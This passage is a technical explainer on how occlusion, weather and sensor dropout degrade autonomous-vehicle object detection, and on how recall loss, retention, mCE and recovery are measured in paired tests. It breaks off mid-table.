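# Occlusion and sensor dropout as safety tests for autonomous-driving perception

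## What a detector does and what these tests take away from it

An automated vehicle steers and brakes using the output of its perception system, which consists of sensors that measure the surroundings and software, called the detector, that finds other road users in the sensor data. These road users, including pedestrians, cyclists, cars and trucks, are called agents. Occlusion is the blocking of the line of sight to all or part of an agent, by an object in the scene or by mud on the lens. Sensor dropout is the loss of some or all of a sensor's data, from single laser points to a complete unit. Occlusion and sensor-dropout tests measure how well the perception system works when part of the data is missing. The tester removes, for example, the part of an image that a parked van would cover, half of the laser points, or a whole camera, and counts the agents that the detector no longer finds.

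Suppose a child is about to step into a city street from behind a parked truck as a driverless car approaches at 30 km/h, or 8.3 m per second. In Santa Monica in January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. A driverless car must complete several steps between first detecting light reflected off a child and starting to brake, and it can miss the child at any of them.

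### From sensor data to the brakes

Most self-driving cars carry cameras and LiDAR, and many add radar. Cameras record colour, edges and light, which helps the software tell a child from a bollard, but they don't measure distance directly. LiDAR fires laser pulses and times their return, which gives a point in three-dimensional space for each return. The LiDAR used for the nuScenes dataset is accurate to about 2 cm and has a range of 70 m (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019, *nuScenes*). But LiDAR points are sparse, and a small, distant road user may return only a handful of them. Radar reaches 200–300 m and measures speed from the Doppler shift of the radio echo, but only speed towards or away from the sensor. Its returns are even sparser than LiDAR's and less exact in position. Radar is cheap and copes well with bad weather, but wet roads and windows can produce echoes from things that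 are not there (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025, *nuScenes Revisited*).

The detector turns all this into a list of 3D boxes. Each box has three coordinates for its centre, a length, width and height, a heading, a class, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Once the child's head and one shoulder clear the truck, the list might gain an entry for a pedestrian 14 m ahead and 2 m to the right, with a confidence of 0.35. The system then drops every box below a confidence threshold. A threshold of 0.3 would keep this entry, but a threshold of 0.4 would remove it, and the rest of the vehicle's software could not react to the child.

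A tracker then joins the boxes from successive frames into one moving agent. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple tracker for data at ten frames per second. It keeps a running score for each track, adding the confidence of every new box that matches, subtracting 0.3 for each frame without a match, and holding the total between 0 and 3. Tracks are pending, live or dead, and only live ones are passed to the rest of the system. A truck that has been in plain view for a while has a score of 3, which takes ten missed frames, or one second, to fall to zero. A child who has just been detected for the first time, with a confidence of 0.35, has a score of 0.05 after one missed frame. The tracker therefore bridges short gaps for agents it is already tracking but does very little for one that is just emerging.

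Misses also account for most of the points this tracker loses. For pedestrians, it loses 48.6 points out of 100 to misses, 12.0 to false alarms and 0.49 to confused identities. Caesar and colleagues measured the detection delay directly in their 2019 tracking challenge. The top-scoring entry took an average of 0.96 s from the start of an agent's track to its first detection, counting the whole track for agents it never detected. The approaching car, travelling at 30 km/h, covers 8 m in that time. The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, can start braking only after the detection, and a hard stop (at 7 m/s²) takes another 5 m.

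### Hits, misses and scores

To score a detector, testers compare its boxes with ground truth, the list of agents that human annotators have marked in the same data. Three public datasets supply most of it:

- **KITTI** (2012), recorded in Karlsruhe, was the first large driving dataset with 3D boxes. It covers only the view to the front, and its 3D benchmark has 7,481 training and 7,518 test scans, by the count in *Object Detection Evaluation*.
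- **nuScenes** (2019) has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds from Boston and Singapore, with six cameras, five radars and one LiDAR covering the full circle.
- **The Waymo Open Dataset** (2019) has 1,150 scenes of the same length from San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View, with five cameras, five LiDARs and no radar.

A predicted box counts as a hit if it lies close enough to a ground-truth box of the same class. KITTI and Waymo measure closeness by overlap, the volume that two boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. Waymo's *3D Detection* sets the minimum overlap at 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians and cyclists, and *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* gives the same figures for KITTI. These thresholds allow less position error for small agents. Sun and colleagues take 4.73 m as a typical vehicle length and 0.9 m for a pedestrian's box. At those lengths, an otherwise perfect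 box can be off lengthwise by 83 cm for a vehicle but only 30 cm for a pedestrian. Camera-based detectors often misjudge distance by more than that, so they would get no credit for pedestrians they had in fact detected.

Caesar and colleagues therefore match boxes by the distance between their centres along the ground, and average the results over thresholds of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. This is fairer to cameras but less strict, since a box 3 m from the child, on the pavement instead of in the road, still counts as a hit at the 4 m threshold.

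Recall is the share of ground-truth agents that the detector finds at a stated confidence threshold. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct. If ten pedestrians are present and the detector returns eight boxes, six of them correct, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. Raising the threshold until four boxes remain, all correct, increases precision to 100% but reduces recall to 40%. Lowering it until there are fourteen boxes, eight of them correct, gives 80% recall and 57% precision. For the child behind the truck, recall matters most. But recall means little without its threshold, because a detector can always increase it by accepting more false alarms, and a car that brakes for objects that aren't there is also dangerous.

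Average precision removes the choice of threshold by taking the area under the curve of precision against recall. With only the three settings above, the area is 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.57, or about 66%. Real benchmarks use many more settings, and nuScenes discards the part of the curve where precision or recall is below 10%. Mean average precision (mAP) averages the result over classes. nuScenes averages forty values, one for each of ten classes at each of four distances.

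Averaging on this scale hides large differences between detectors. In the 2019 results, PointPillars, a LiDAR detector, scored 30.5% mAP, and MonoDIS, a camera detector, scored 30.4%. But PointPillars scored 59.7% on pedestrians and 1.1% on bicycles, while MonoDIS scored 37.0% and 24.5%. Neither the mAP nor the pedestrian score measures performance on children separately, because the benchmark merges the annotators' "child" label into "pedestrian". It also excludes strollers and wheelchairs from scoring.

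The nuScenes detection score, NDS, adds the quality of the boxes:

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,e_i)\big)\Big]$$

The five errors $e_i$ concern position, size, heading, speed and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing). For PointPillars they were 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37. Subtracting each from 1 and adding the results gives 3.00. Adding five times the mAP of 0.305, which is 1.525, and dividing the total by ten gives a score of 45.3%. MonoDIS had a nearly identical mAP but scored only 38.4%, largely because it estimated speed poorly.

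The scorer computes those errors only on boxes that matched an agent. A missed child adds no position error, so NDS falls less sharply than mAP when occlusion makes a detector miss agents. If PointPillars lost half its mAP but its remaining correct boxes were as good as before, NDS would fall only from 45.3% to 37.6%. However, Fong and colleagues cite evidence that NDS tracks the quality of the resulting driving plan better than mAP does. Since 2020, nuScenes has also had a measure that compares the plan made from a detector's boxes with the plan made from the human labels, which is closer to what a safety argument needs.

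### Four ways to lose the child

"Occlusion" can mean different things in this literature. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, present an "occluded" version of nuScenes where the term covers dirt and scratches on a lens, random loss of LiDAR points and a radar that delivers no data. Four situations are worth distinguishing because they differ in what a better detector could do about them.

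The child may be **partly hidden**, with a head above the bonnet or legs below the bumper. Some evidence still reaches the sensors, so a better detector could in principle find the child from a single frame. Datasets grade such cases in rough steps. KITTI sorts its test cases by the height of the bounding box, how much of it runs off the edge of the image, and how occluded the object is, from "fully visible" to "difficult to see". Waymo puts agents with five or fewer LiDAR points in its harder category.

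Or the child may be **fully hidden**, with the truck blocking every sensor. No detector can find the child from that frame, because the data are the same whether or not the child is there. A single frame can still show which space is unknown. *What You See is What You Get* (Hu, Ziglar and colleagues, 2020) traces each laser ray from the sensor, treating the space up to the point of return as free and the space beyond it as unknown. A planner can slow down for unknown space, but the tests don't credit the detector for identifying it or penalize the detector for missing the child. Waymo ignores labelled boxes without LiDAR points, and nuScenes discards boxes with neither LiDAR nor radar points, so the fully hidden child is usually missing from the ground truth. A detector could therefore have 100% recall on either dataset without being tested on this situation.

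Synthetic tests can instead penalize a detector for missing objects it had no data to detect. Kumar and colleagues delete sensor data but leave the annotations unchanged, so an agent that has lost every point and pixel may still count as a miss.

Whether an agent is fully hidden also depends on the sensor. A roof-mounted LiDAR may detect an agent over a bonnet that blocks a camera's view, and Fong and colleagues concede that nuScenes therefore penalises camera-only detectors for missing agents that no camera could have detected.

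A **degraded sensor** has an open line of sight but a poor signal, for example because water smears the image or fog thins out the LiDAR points. A better detector can often still find the child from one frame, unless too little signal is left. An **absent sensor** delivers nothing, so detection depends on whether another sensor covers the same area. The front and side cameras in nuScenes each span 70° and point 55° apart. Without the front camera, a wedge about 40° wide straight ahead has no image. The LiDAR still covers that wedge, so a detector that can work without the missing camera could find the child there, but a camera-only detector could not.

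Published detection scores may reflect more than a single frame of data. The nuScenes rules let a detector use the preceding half second of data, and PointPillars improved from 21.9% to 28.8% mAP when Caesar and colleagues gave it ten LiDAR sweeps instead of one.

### Testing from the outside

Nearly all of this can be measured with black-box tests, which change the detector's inputs and record its outputs without using the model's weights, code or internal signals. Regulators, fleet buyers and outside researchers may only be able to run this kind of test, since developers have commercial reasons to keep those internals private.

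Many academic studies work the same way even though they use open models. A good reason, which Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) give in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, is that an explanation traced through one model's internals depends on that model's architecture and does not carry over to the next. They ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector, both with public weights, on nuScenes and recorded which of the 187,544 annotated objects each one found. With overlap and confidence thresholds both at 0.3, the camera detector's recall was 46.4% and the LiDAR detector's was 60.2%. Of all objects, 31.2% were missed by both detectors, as were 37.1% of pedestrians. These are capable models, with mAPs of 55.0% and 65.5%. The study's best detector combining the two sensors reached 72.1%.

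How much an outside tester can learn depends on which parts of the system they can access. With a software interface, they can feed in altered recordings and read the list of agents the system outputs. If the product outputs only the boxes that pass its own confidence threshold, the tester can measure recall at that threshold but not mAP, which also requires the low-confidence boxes. A tester who has only the finished car has to put a real truck and a dummy child on a track and observe when the car brakes. If it stops late, they can't tell from the test whether the detector, the tracker or the planner was at fault.

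## Theory: how obstacles, distance and weather remove the evidence

### The shadow behind an obstacle

Whether a parked vehicle hides the child depends on three heights and two distances. Put a sensor at height $H$ and an obstacle of height $h$ at distance $d$. The lowest sightline that clears the obstacle starts at $H$ and passes through $h$ at distance $d$, so at distance $x$ its height is

$$y(x) = H - (H-h)\,\frac{x}{d}$$

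A sensor can't detect anything behind an obstacle and below the line that runs from the sensor over the obstacle's top edge. For a roof-mounted LiDAR 1.8 m above the road and a parked car 1.5 m high at 10 m, this line drops 3 cm per metre and is 1.41 m high at 13 m from the sensor. The top 0.34 m of a 1.75 m adult standing there, roughly the head and neck, is visible. A 1.1 m child at the same spot is completely hidden, and would have to be more than 23 m from the sensor for the top of the head to show over the car. The line reaches the ground at 60 m.

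With a truck 3.5 m high, $H-h$ is negative and the line rises with distance. It is 4.01 m high at 13 m, so the truck hides both the adult and the child however far behind it they stand.

A higher sensor helps only to a limited extent. At 2.5 m, the sightline over the parked car is still 1.20 m high at 13 m, 10 cm above the child's head. At 1.5 m, the sensor is level with the car's roof, so the sightline is horizontal and the child never appears over the roof. The distance $d$ runs to the far edge of the roof when the sensor is higher than the obstacle, because the sightline has to clear that edge, and to the near edge when the sensor is lower. The roadside measurements in *MR-LiDAR* (2026) suggest that the edge of the shadow depends on this geometry and is largely independent of the number of laser beams.

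The same proportion applies horizontally. If the truck's side is 1.8 m to the right of the sensor's path and its far corner is 12 m ahead, the sightline past that corner is 1.8 × 14/12 = 2.1 m to the right at a distance of 14 m. The truck hides anyone at that distance who is standing further right. After the car has driven another 5 m, the corner is 7 m ahead, the same spot is 9 m ahead, and the sightline there has moved out to 2.3 m. The sensor can now see 20 cm further to the right at that spot, but the car has 5 m less in which to stop.

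Planning software often uses a cruder version seen from above. *Clutter Resilient Occlusion Avoidance for Tightly-Coupled Motion-Assisted Detection* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats each obstacle as a circle and counts a target as hidden if the sightline to it crosses a circle. That test ignores height, so it would count the adult behind the parked car as hidden even though the adult's head is visible. *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) defines the hidden region as the part of the map that is neither occupied by an object nor visible to the vehicle.

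### Points on a pedestrian

Distance removes evidence even without an obstacle, because laser beams spread apart as they travel. The nuScenes cars carry a 32-beam LiDAR with a vertical spacing of 1.33° between beams, according to Velodyne's datasheet, *HDL-32E* (2018). *Multi-Space Alignments Towards Universal LiDAR Segmentation* (2024) gives the sensor's horizontal resolution as about 1,080 points per turn at 20 turns a second, or one point every 0.33°. Neighbouring points are therefore about 46 cm apart vertically and 12 cm apart horizontally at 20 m, and twice as far apart at 40 m.

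The number of points on an agent is roughly its visible area divided by the area of one such gap:

$$N \approx \frac{f A}{R^2\,\Delta_v\,\Delta_h}$$

Here $A$ is the agent's area as seen from the sensor, $f$ the fraction of it in view, $R$ the distance, and $\Delta_v$ and $\Delta_h$ the vertical and horizontal spacings in radians (0.0232 and 0.0058). A pedestrian 1.75 m tall and 0.5 m wide gets about 16 points at 20 m and 4 at 40 m. A child 1.1 m tall and 0.35 m wide gets about 7 points at 20 m and 2 at 40 m. These are averages. At 40 m the beams are 93 cm apart vertically, so the child may get one or two rows of points depending on where the beams fall.

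The losses from partial occlusion and distance multiply. An adult in full view at 13 m would return about 38 points. Only about one row of beams hits the 0.34 m visible above the parked car, and a head 20 cm wide returns about three points from that row.

There is no physical threshold for how many LiDAR points are enough to detect an object, and researchers choose different ones. Xie and colleagues count a car with fewer than 10 points as undetectable. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, a simulated dataset of driving in fog, label a vehicle only if it returns at least five points. Detectors do find agents with fewer points than these, but less often. *Understanding the Domain Gap in LiDAR Object Detection Networks* (2022) reports that recall rose with the average number of points per object for every pairing of training and test sensor it tried. Yang and Bos (2026), in *Beyond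 the Snowflakes*, found that point count and distance best predicted whether five LiDAR detectors would find a car, together accounting for 40–50% of the weight in the predictions.

Even a good LiDAR gets no points back from some objects. *Far3Det* (2022) reports that these make up 15.6% of all annotated objects in nuScenes. Obstacles blocked about two thirds of them, and the rest had a clear line of sight but were apparently too far away.

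### Random loss is not a shadow

A simple way to imitate sensor dropout is to delete LiDAR points at random. If each point is deleted with probability $r$, independently of the others, an agent with $n$ points loses all of them with probability $r^n$. At $r = 0.9$, this probability is 19% for the pedestrian with 16 points at 20 m and 66% for the one with 4 points at 40 m. At $r = 0.5$, the figures are 0.002% and 6%. Random deletion is therefore unlikely to remove a nearby agent completely unless $r is very high, but it can remove distant agents at much lower values of $r$.

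Deleting points also has much the same effect as moving the agent further away. The number of points on an agent falls with the square of its distance, so deleting 90% of them reduces the count as much as multiplying the distance by √10, or about 3.2. A pedestrian at 20 m keeps about as many points as it would have at 63 m.

A shadow removes points in a different pattern from random deletion, even when both remove the same number. If twenty pedestrians have 16 points each, randomly deleting 90% of the points leaves about 32, spread over about 16 of the pedestrians. Each pedestrian has only a 1.7% chance of keeping five or more, so a detector that needs five points will most likely find nobody. A wall that hides eighteen of the twenty also removes 90% of the points, but it leaves the other two pedestrians with all 16 of theirs, so the same detector finds both.

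Random deletion and occlusion also differ over time. Under random deletion, each LiDAR turn draws a new sample, so a detector that pools ten turns has 160 chances of a point on a pedestrian at 20 m. Even at 90% deletion, the chance of getting none is about one in twenty million. If a truck hides the pedestrian throughout, pooling ten turns still yields no points. When some points do survive, random deletion leaves them spread thinly from head to foot, and a detector can still estimate height and position from them. A parked car may leave only the head visible above its roof, so the detector has to infer the rest of the body. A good score under random deletion is therefore weak evidence that a detector can cope with parked trucks, which is why testers also build masks that follow the sightlines.

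### Fog, rain, snow and dirt

A LiDAR pulse loses strength on the way to the agent and again on the way back. Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*, write the returning power, in arbitrary units, as

$$P = \frac{\rho\, e^{-2\alpha R}}{R^2}$$

Here $\rho$ is the reflectivity of the surface, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly the air absorbs and scatters light. The factor $R^2$ appears because reflected light spreads out, and the exponent contains a 2 because the pulse crosses the fog twice. If $P$ falls below the weakest signal the receiver can detect, the sensor loses the point. Kilic and colleagues set this limit so that, in clear air, a surface with 90% reflectivity is just detectable at the sensor's stated maximum range.

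The formula explains why fog removes a larger share of points from distant, dark objects than from near, bright ones. A white van nearby returns far more power than the receiver needs, so it can lose most of that power without losing a point. A distant dark coat returns barely enough to be detected, so even a small loss can remove its points. *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) reports fog tests in which the result also depended on distance, reflectivity and fog density together. The table below applies the formula to a sensor with a 100 m range, using the three fog densities of Panwar and colleagues.

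| Visibility | $\alpha$ per metre | Power left after 20 m and back | Range for a 90% reflective surface | Range for a 10% reflective coat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 0 | 100% | 100 m | 33 m |
| 165 m | 0.018 | 49% | 45 m | 22 m |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 30% | 35 m | 19 m |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 9% | 24 m | 14 m |

At 30 km/h, a car travels 13 m during the average detection delay and a hard stop. In the densest fog, a child in a dark coat would return a first point at 14 m, leaving a margin of about 1 m. These figures are rough because receivers differ.

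Fog also adds false points to a LiDAR scan. Its droplets scatter some of each pulse straight back (backscatter), so the receiver gets two overlapping echoes, a weakened one from the solid object and a broad one from the fog close to the sensor. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) shows that in thick enough fog, the fog's echo can be stronger than that of an object 30 m away. A LiDAR that keeps only the strongest echo then records a point in mid-air and none on the object. This happens mostly where no solid surface is nearby. In one of the paper's real scenes, a hillside on the left of the road produced clean returns, while false ones filled the open ground on the right. Some LiDARs can record the last echo as well as the strongest, which reduces the number of false points but doesn't eliminate them.

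Rain weakens the pulse much less than fog does. By a formula that Kilic and colleagues quote, rain of 10 mm per hour weakens it by about 6 decibels per kilometre, so a pulse that travels 40 m and back loses only 11% of its power. Fog with 100 m visibility attenuates about twenty times as strongly. Rain interferes mainly through single large drops, which can send back more light than the agent behind them, especially close to the sensor, where a drop covers more of the narrow beam. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) explains that a wet road acts partly as a mirror and reflects the pulse forwards, away from the sensor, so that points on the ground disappear. Software that traces rays to find free space then has fewer measurements to use.

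Spray from other vehicles combines several of these effects. In *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021), it lowered the contrast of the camera image and added clutter to the LiDAR data. Droplets collected on one LiDAR with no cleaning mechanism until the detector could no longer find the vehicle producing the spray. Another LiDAR had a rotating housing that threw the water off.

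Falling snow scatters light much as large raindrops do, but Yang and Bos found that detection improved as real snowfall got heavier. They tested five detectors, all trained on clear-weather KITTI data, on scans from Michigan's Upper Peninsula in which snowflakes made up as much as 28% of the points. The flakes did do harm, because filtering them out improved average precision by 6.72% on average. But average precision still rose with snowfall after filtering, because cars in heavier snow returned more points. Yang and Bos hypothesize that lying snow makes a car bigger and covers its shiny paint with a matt surface that scatters more light back to the sensor. On a second snowy dataset, the trend was similar and the filter made almost no difference. Simulations that add only airborne flakes miss this effect, and results for snow-covered parked cars are a poor guide to how well a detector would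 find a child in a wet coat.

Dirt on a sensor follows the shadow geometry with a very small $d$. The 32-beam LiDAR is 85 mm across, so its cover sits about 4 cm from the centre. A patch of mud 2 cm wide, which is wider than the beam, casts a shadow about 9 m wide at 20 m. The shadow moves with the car, so driving on doesn't open the view as it does with a parked truck. The effect of water on the cover is harder to predict, because a droplet bends the beam as well as blocking it. *Investigation of Automotive LiDAR Vision in Rain from Material and Optical Perspectives* compared four coatings under single drops. An ordinary water-repellent cover did worst, apparently because water formed hemispheres on it that deflected the beam. A cover that water wets easily did better, and an extremely repellent one did best.

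Cameras lose contrast where LiDAR loses points. The standard model, which Panwar and colleagues use, mixes the true brightness $J$ of each pixel with the brightness $A$ of the fog:

$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta x}$$

where $\beta$ plays the same role as $\alpha$. In fog with 100 m visibility, $t$ is 0.30 at 40 m. If a dark coat has a brightness of 0.1 and the wall just behind it 0.5, a difference of 0.4 shrinks to 0.12. A drop or smear on the lens causes blur instead, spreading the light from each point over neighbouring pixels, so that edges soften even at close range.

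Radar still works in fog because its waves are about 4 mm long, and fog droplets, at 1–40 thousandths of a millimetre, are too small to scatter the waves much. Panwar and colleagues therefore left the radar data in their foggy scenes unchanged. Sensors also fail in fair weather. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists many such faults, including misaligned radars, dead camera pixels, fading LiDAR emitters and worn scanning parts. Park, Cho and colleagues (2023) found in *An Automotive LiDAR Performance Test Method in Dynamic Driving Conditions* that bright sunlight can also degrade a LiDAR.

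### From weak evidence to a missed agent

A detector can still find an object if some points or pixels remain, but the box's confidence score can end up too low for several reasons.

Many LiDAR detectors learn a confidence that reflects how well the predicted box fits the object. *Behind the Curtain* (Xu, Zhong and Neumann, 2021) uses a common training rule based on the overlap (intersection over union) between the predicted and true boxes. The target confidence is 1 if the overlap is more than 75%, 0 if it is 25% or less, and twice the overlap minus 0.5 in between. Suppose the detector sees only a pedestrian's head and places the box 45 cm too far back. If the true box is 0.9 m long, the overlap is one third and the target confidence is 0.17. A confidence threshold of 0.3 would discard the box, even though the detector had found a real pedestrian.

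Crowding can also cause missed detections. A detector usually proposes many boxes for each object, and a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes others that overlap it too much. When two people stand one behind the other, this step can treat their boxes as duplicates. If their boxes in a camera image are equally tall and 50 pixels wide, and one is shifted 15 pixels sideways, they overlap by 54%. With a limit of 50%, the step deletes the half-hidden person's box. The problem is smaller for boxes on the ground plane, since two people can't occupy the same spot, but a misplaced box can still overlap its neighbour. Some newer detectors learn to give one box per object and skip this step.

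Training data also lower a detector's confidence. Heavily hidden agents are a minority in recorded traffic, some are never labelled, and FogDrive leaves out pedestrians altogether. Such data contain few examples of a child visible only as three points beside a bonnet, and many similar clusters that are wing mirrors or bushes. If one such cluster in twenty is a person, a confidence of 0.05 is correct, but the car still misses the child because its threshold is higher. Better training can help a detector distinguish children from mirrors where the points differ, but where they don't, the only choices are to accept more false alarms or to slow down.

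Fusion, which combines data from several sensors in one detector, should help because fog or a dirty cover rarely affects every sensor equally. But if the LiDAR worked in nearly every training example, the network may have learned to take positions from LiDAR and use the camera mainly to tell classes apart. When the LiDAR points then disappear, the detector may draw no box around a child who is clearly visible in the image. As Possenti and colleagues point out, fusion can also mask a weakened sensor without identifying which one is at fault, so the vehicle may drive on with less redundancy than its designers assumed. It is hard to tell from a detector's design how much it relies on one sensor, but a tester can find out by removing the sensors one at a time.

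### Putting the missing points back

This suggests that missing points are the main reason LiDAR detectors miss partly hidden agents. *Behind the Curtain* (Xu et al., 2021) tested the idea by putting the points back. It distinguishes three causes of missing shape in LiDAR scans. In external occlusion, another object blocks the beam. In signal miss, the beam reaches the car but too little light returns, because of the surface's material or angle. In self-occlusion, the near side of the car hides its far side. Self-occlusion affects every object in every scan, so even when KITTI labels a car "fully visible", the LiDAR records only part of it.

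The researchers filled the gaps in each incomplete car using other cars in the dataset. They first mirrored the car's own points about its long axis, since cars are roughly symmetric. They then searched for the three best matches, which were cars of similar size that covered the visible points and could supply the missing ones. They restored the points lost to external occlusion first, then also those lost to signal miss, and finally those on the car's far side. At each stage they retrained PV-RCNN, a leading LiDAR detector of the time, and tested it on data restored in the same way.

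On the original data, average precision fell as the labelled occlusion level rose. Restoring missing points narrowed the differences between KITTI's three levels, and restoring all of them eliminated the differences and raised average precision above 99% at every level.

This strongly supports the missing points as the cause, but the experiment relied on information that no car on the road will have. Xu and colleagues used the human-labelled boxes to decide where to put the borrowed points, in the test data as well as in training. A complete car-shaped cloud of points inside the correct box reveals the box's position and size as well as the car's shape. The 99% is therefore an upper limit on what perfect knowledge of the hidden shape could achieve.

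Their own detector, BtcDet, had to estimate the hidden shape without the labels, and it achieved only a small part of the improvement possible with them. On KITTI cars of moderate difficulty, it reached 86.57% average precision, against 83.71% for the same design without the estimated shapes. On pedestrians, which were harder to detect, BtcDet beat PV-RCNN in the validation data, by 61.19% to 56.67%, but lost to it on the separate test set, by 41.63% to 43.29%. Xu and colleagues attribute this to pedestrians having so few points that the estimated shape depends on a handful of them.

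## How to measure what is lost and what is recovered

### The same frames twice

To measure how much a mask or a dead sensor degrades detection, the tester runs the detector twice on the same recording, once with clean data and once with the perturbation. The frames, ground-truth agents, rule for matching boxes to agents and confidence threshold stay the same, so any difference in the results comes from the perturbation. Comparing a foggy recording with a clear one from another day would be a much weaker test, because the foggy streets might have had more parked trucks or fewer pedestrians.

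Pairing also shows what happened to each agent. The detector may find an agent in both runs, in neither, only in the clean run, or only in the perturbed run. The last outcome can occur when a mask removes clutter that had been interfering with detection, or when it raises a confidence score just past the detection threshold, for example from 0.29 to 0.31. The totals alone can't show whether a fall from 800 detected agents to 560 means that the detector lost 240 agents, or lost 260 and gained 20.

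The confidence threshold should stay where the developer set it, because the car won't lower it when a truck comes into view. Comparing two detectors is harder, since a confidence of 0.3 from one network may not mean the same as 0.3 from another. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ran three systems on nuScenes at a threshold of 0.1. AB3DMOT, which uses LiDAR, found 70% of the cars, and BEVFusion, which also uses cameras, found 60%. But AB3DMOT reported 36,239 false cars and BEVFusion 3,440, with each false car counted once regardless of how long it lasted. Part of the gap in recall may therefore reflect how strict each system is at that threshold. A fairer comparison would set each detector's threshold to give the same false-alarm rate on clean data, then keep that threshold for the perturbed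 run.

### Loss and retention

Let $R_c$ be recall on clean data and $R_p$ recall under the perturbation. Then

$$\text{recall loss} = R_c - R_p, \qquad \text{retention rate} = \frac{R_p}{R_c}$$

If 1,000 agents are present and the detector finds 800 on clean data and 560 under a mask, the recall loss is 24 percentage points and the retention rate is 70%. The recall loss is the number of extra agents missed per hundred present. The retention rate is recall under the mask divided by recall on clean data.

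Benchmarks apply many perturbations at several severities and need a summary. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Robo3D*, use two, which other benchmarks have also adopted. Write $A_{i,l}$ for a detector's score (such as NDS, as a fraction of 1) under perturbation $i$ at severity $l$. The corruption error (CE) and resilience rate (RR) over three severities are

$$\text{CE}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-A_{i,l})}{\sum_{l=1}^{3}(1-A^{\text{base}}_{i,l})}, \qquad \text{RR}_i = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{3}A_{i,l}}{3\,A_{\text{clean}}}$$

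where "base" marks a reference detector that the benchmark's designers choose. Averaging over all $N$ perturbations gives the two headline figures:

$$\text{mCE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{CE}_i, \qquad \text{mRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{RR}_i$$

The mRR is a retention rate, so higher is better. The mCE is the detector's shortfall from a perfect score as a percentage of the reference detector's shortfall, so lower is better and the reference itself gets 100%.

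The two measures can rank detectors in opposite orders. The table has two LiDAR detectors from Robo3D and two camera detectors from a sister benchmark in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024). All figures are percentages, and the third column is the average over all perturbations and severities.

| Detector | Clean NDS | Perturbed NDS | mRR | mCE |
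|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars (LiDAR) | 43.3 | 33.5 | 77.2 | 102.9 |
| CenterPoint-HR (LiDAR) | 50.3 | 37.9 | 75.3 | 95.8 |
| DETR3D (camera) | 42.2 | 29.9 | 70.8 | 100.0 |
| Sparse4D (camera) | 54.4 | 29.9 | 55.0 | 100.0 |

PointPillars had the highest retention of the five LiDAR detectors that Kong and colleagues tested on nuScenes, but also the worst mCE. It kept a larger share of its score because it started with a lower one. CenterPoint-HR lost more but still scored higher under perturbation. In the extreme case, a detector that finds only buses at close range would be useless in any weather, yet it might keep nearly all of its detections in fog.

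The camera detectors show the reverse problem. Sparse4D and DETR3D have the same mCE because they did equally well on average on perturbed data. But Sparse4D was 12 points better on clean data and lost all of that advantage under perturbation. A buyer who looked only at mCE would miss this loss. Looking only at mRR might lead a buyer to reject Sparse4D, even though it matched DETR3D on perturbed data and did much better on clean data. Publishing the clean and perturbed scores themselves avoids both mistakes.

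The mCE also depends heavily on the reference detector. *RoboBEV*, the benchmark's public results page by Xie, Kong and colleagues, lists an mCE of 43.8% for BEVFusion under six kinds of camera damage. BEVFusion scores this well because it also had an intact LiDAR, while the reference, DETR3D, has only cameras. The same page gives an NDS of 69.3% for BEVFusion's LiDAR-only version, which camera damage can't affect. Using that version as the reference raises the mCE to 99.2%. The damaged cameras therefore added almost nothing to the LiDAR, and in simulated darkness they made the result slightly worse.

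How to weight perturbations in an average is also a choice. In Robo3D's nuScenes tests, CenterPoint-HR kept 99% of its score on wet ground and 46% when the simulated LiDAR had fewer beams and points, and the two results count equally in Robo3D's mRR. For a car that drives in a dry city with an ageing LiDAR, the second result should count for more.

### Why mAP can miss a fall in recall

Average precision depends on how a detector's boxes rank by confidence, not on the confidence values themselves. It therefore stays the same when a perturbation lowers every confidence by the same factor.

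Suppose ten pedestrians are present and a detector returns eight correct boxes, with confidences of 0.90, 0.84, 0.76, 0.70, 0.64, 0.60, 0.56 and 0.50, and a few false ones at 0.30. Dirt on the sensor then halves every confidence. The correct boxes still rank above the false ones, so average precision doesn't change. But if the car discards boxes with confidence below 0.4, its recall falls from 80% to 20%, because only two of the eight correct boxes, now at 0.45 and 0.42, still pass.

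Real perturbations don't scale every confidence equally, and mAP usually falls, but it may fall by less than recall does at the vehicle's confidence threshold. It can also fall by more, for instance if fog adds many false boxes with confidences below that threshold. For a safety claim, recall and the number of false alarms at the vehicle's threshold are more informative, with mAP as a supplement.

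### Counting what a remedy wins back

A remedy is anything that might restore lost detections, such as a second sensor, a memory of earlier frames or retraining on masked data. The tester adds a third run, with the perturbation and the remedy together, and calculates

$$\text{recovery fraction} = \frac{\text{remedied} - \text{perturbed}}{\text{clean} - \text{perturbed}}$$

In the example, suppose the remedy finds 140 of the agents that the masked detector missed but loses 20 that the masked detector had found. The number of detected agents increases from 560 to 680.

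| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall loss under the mask | (800 − 560) / 1,000 | 24 points |
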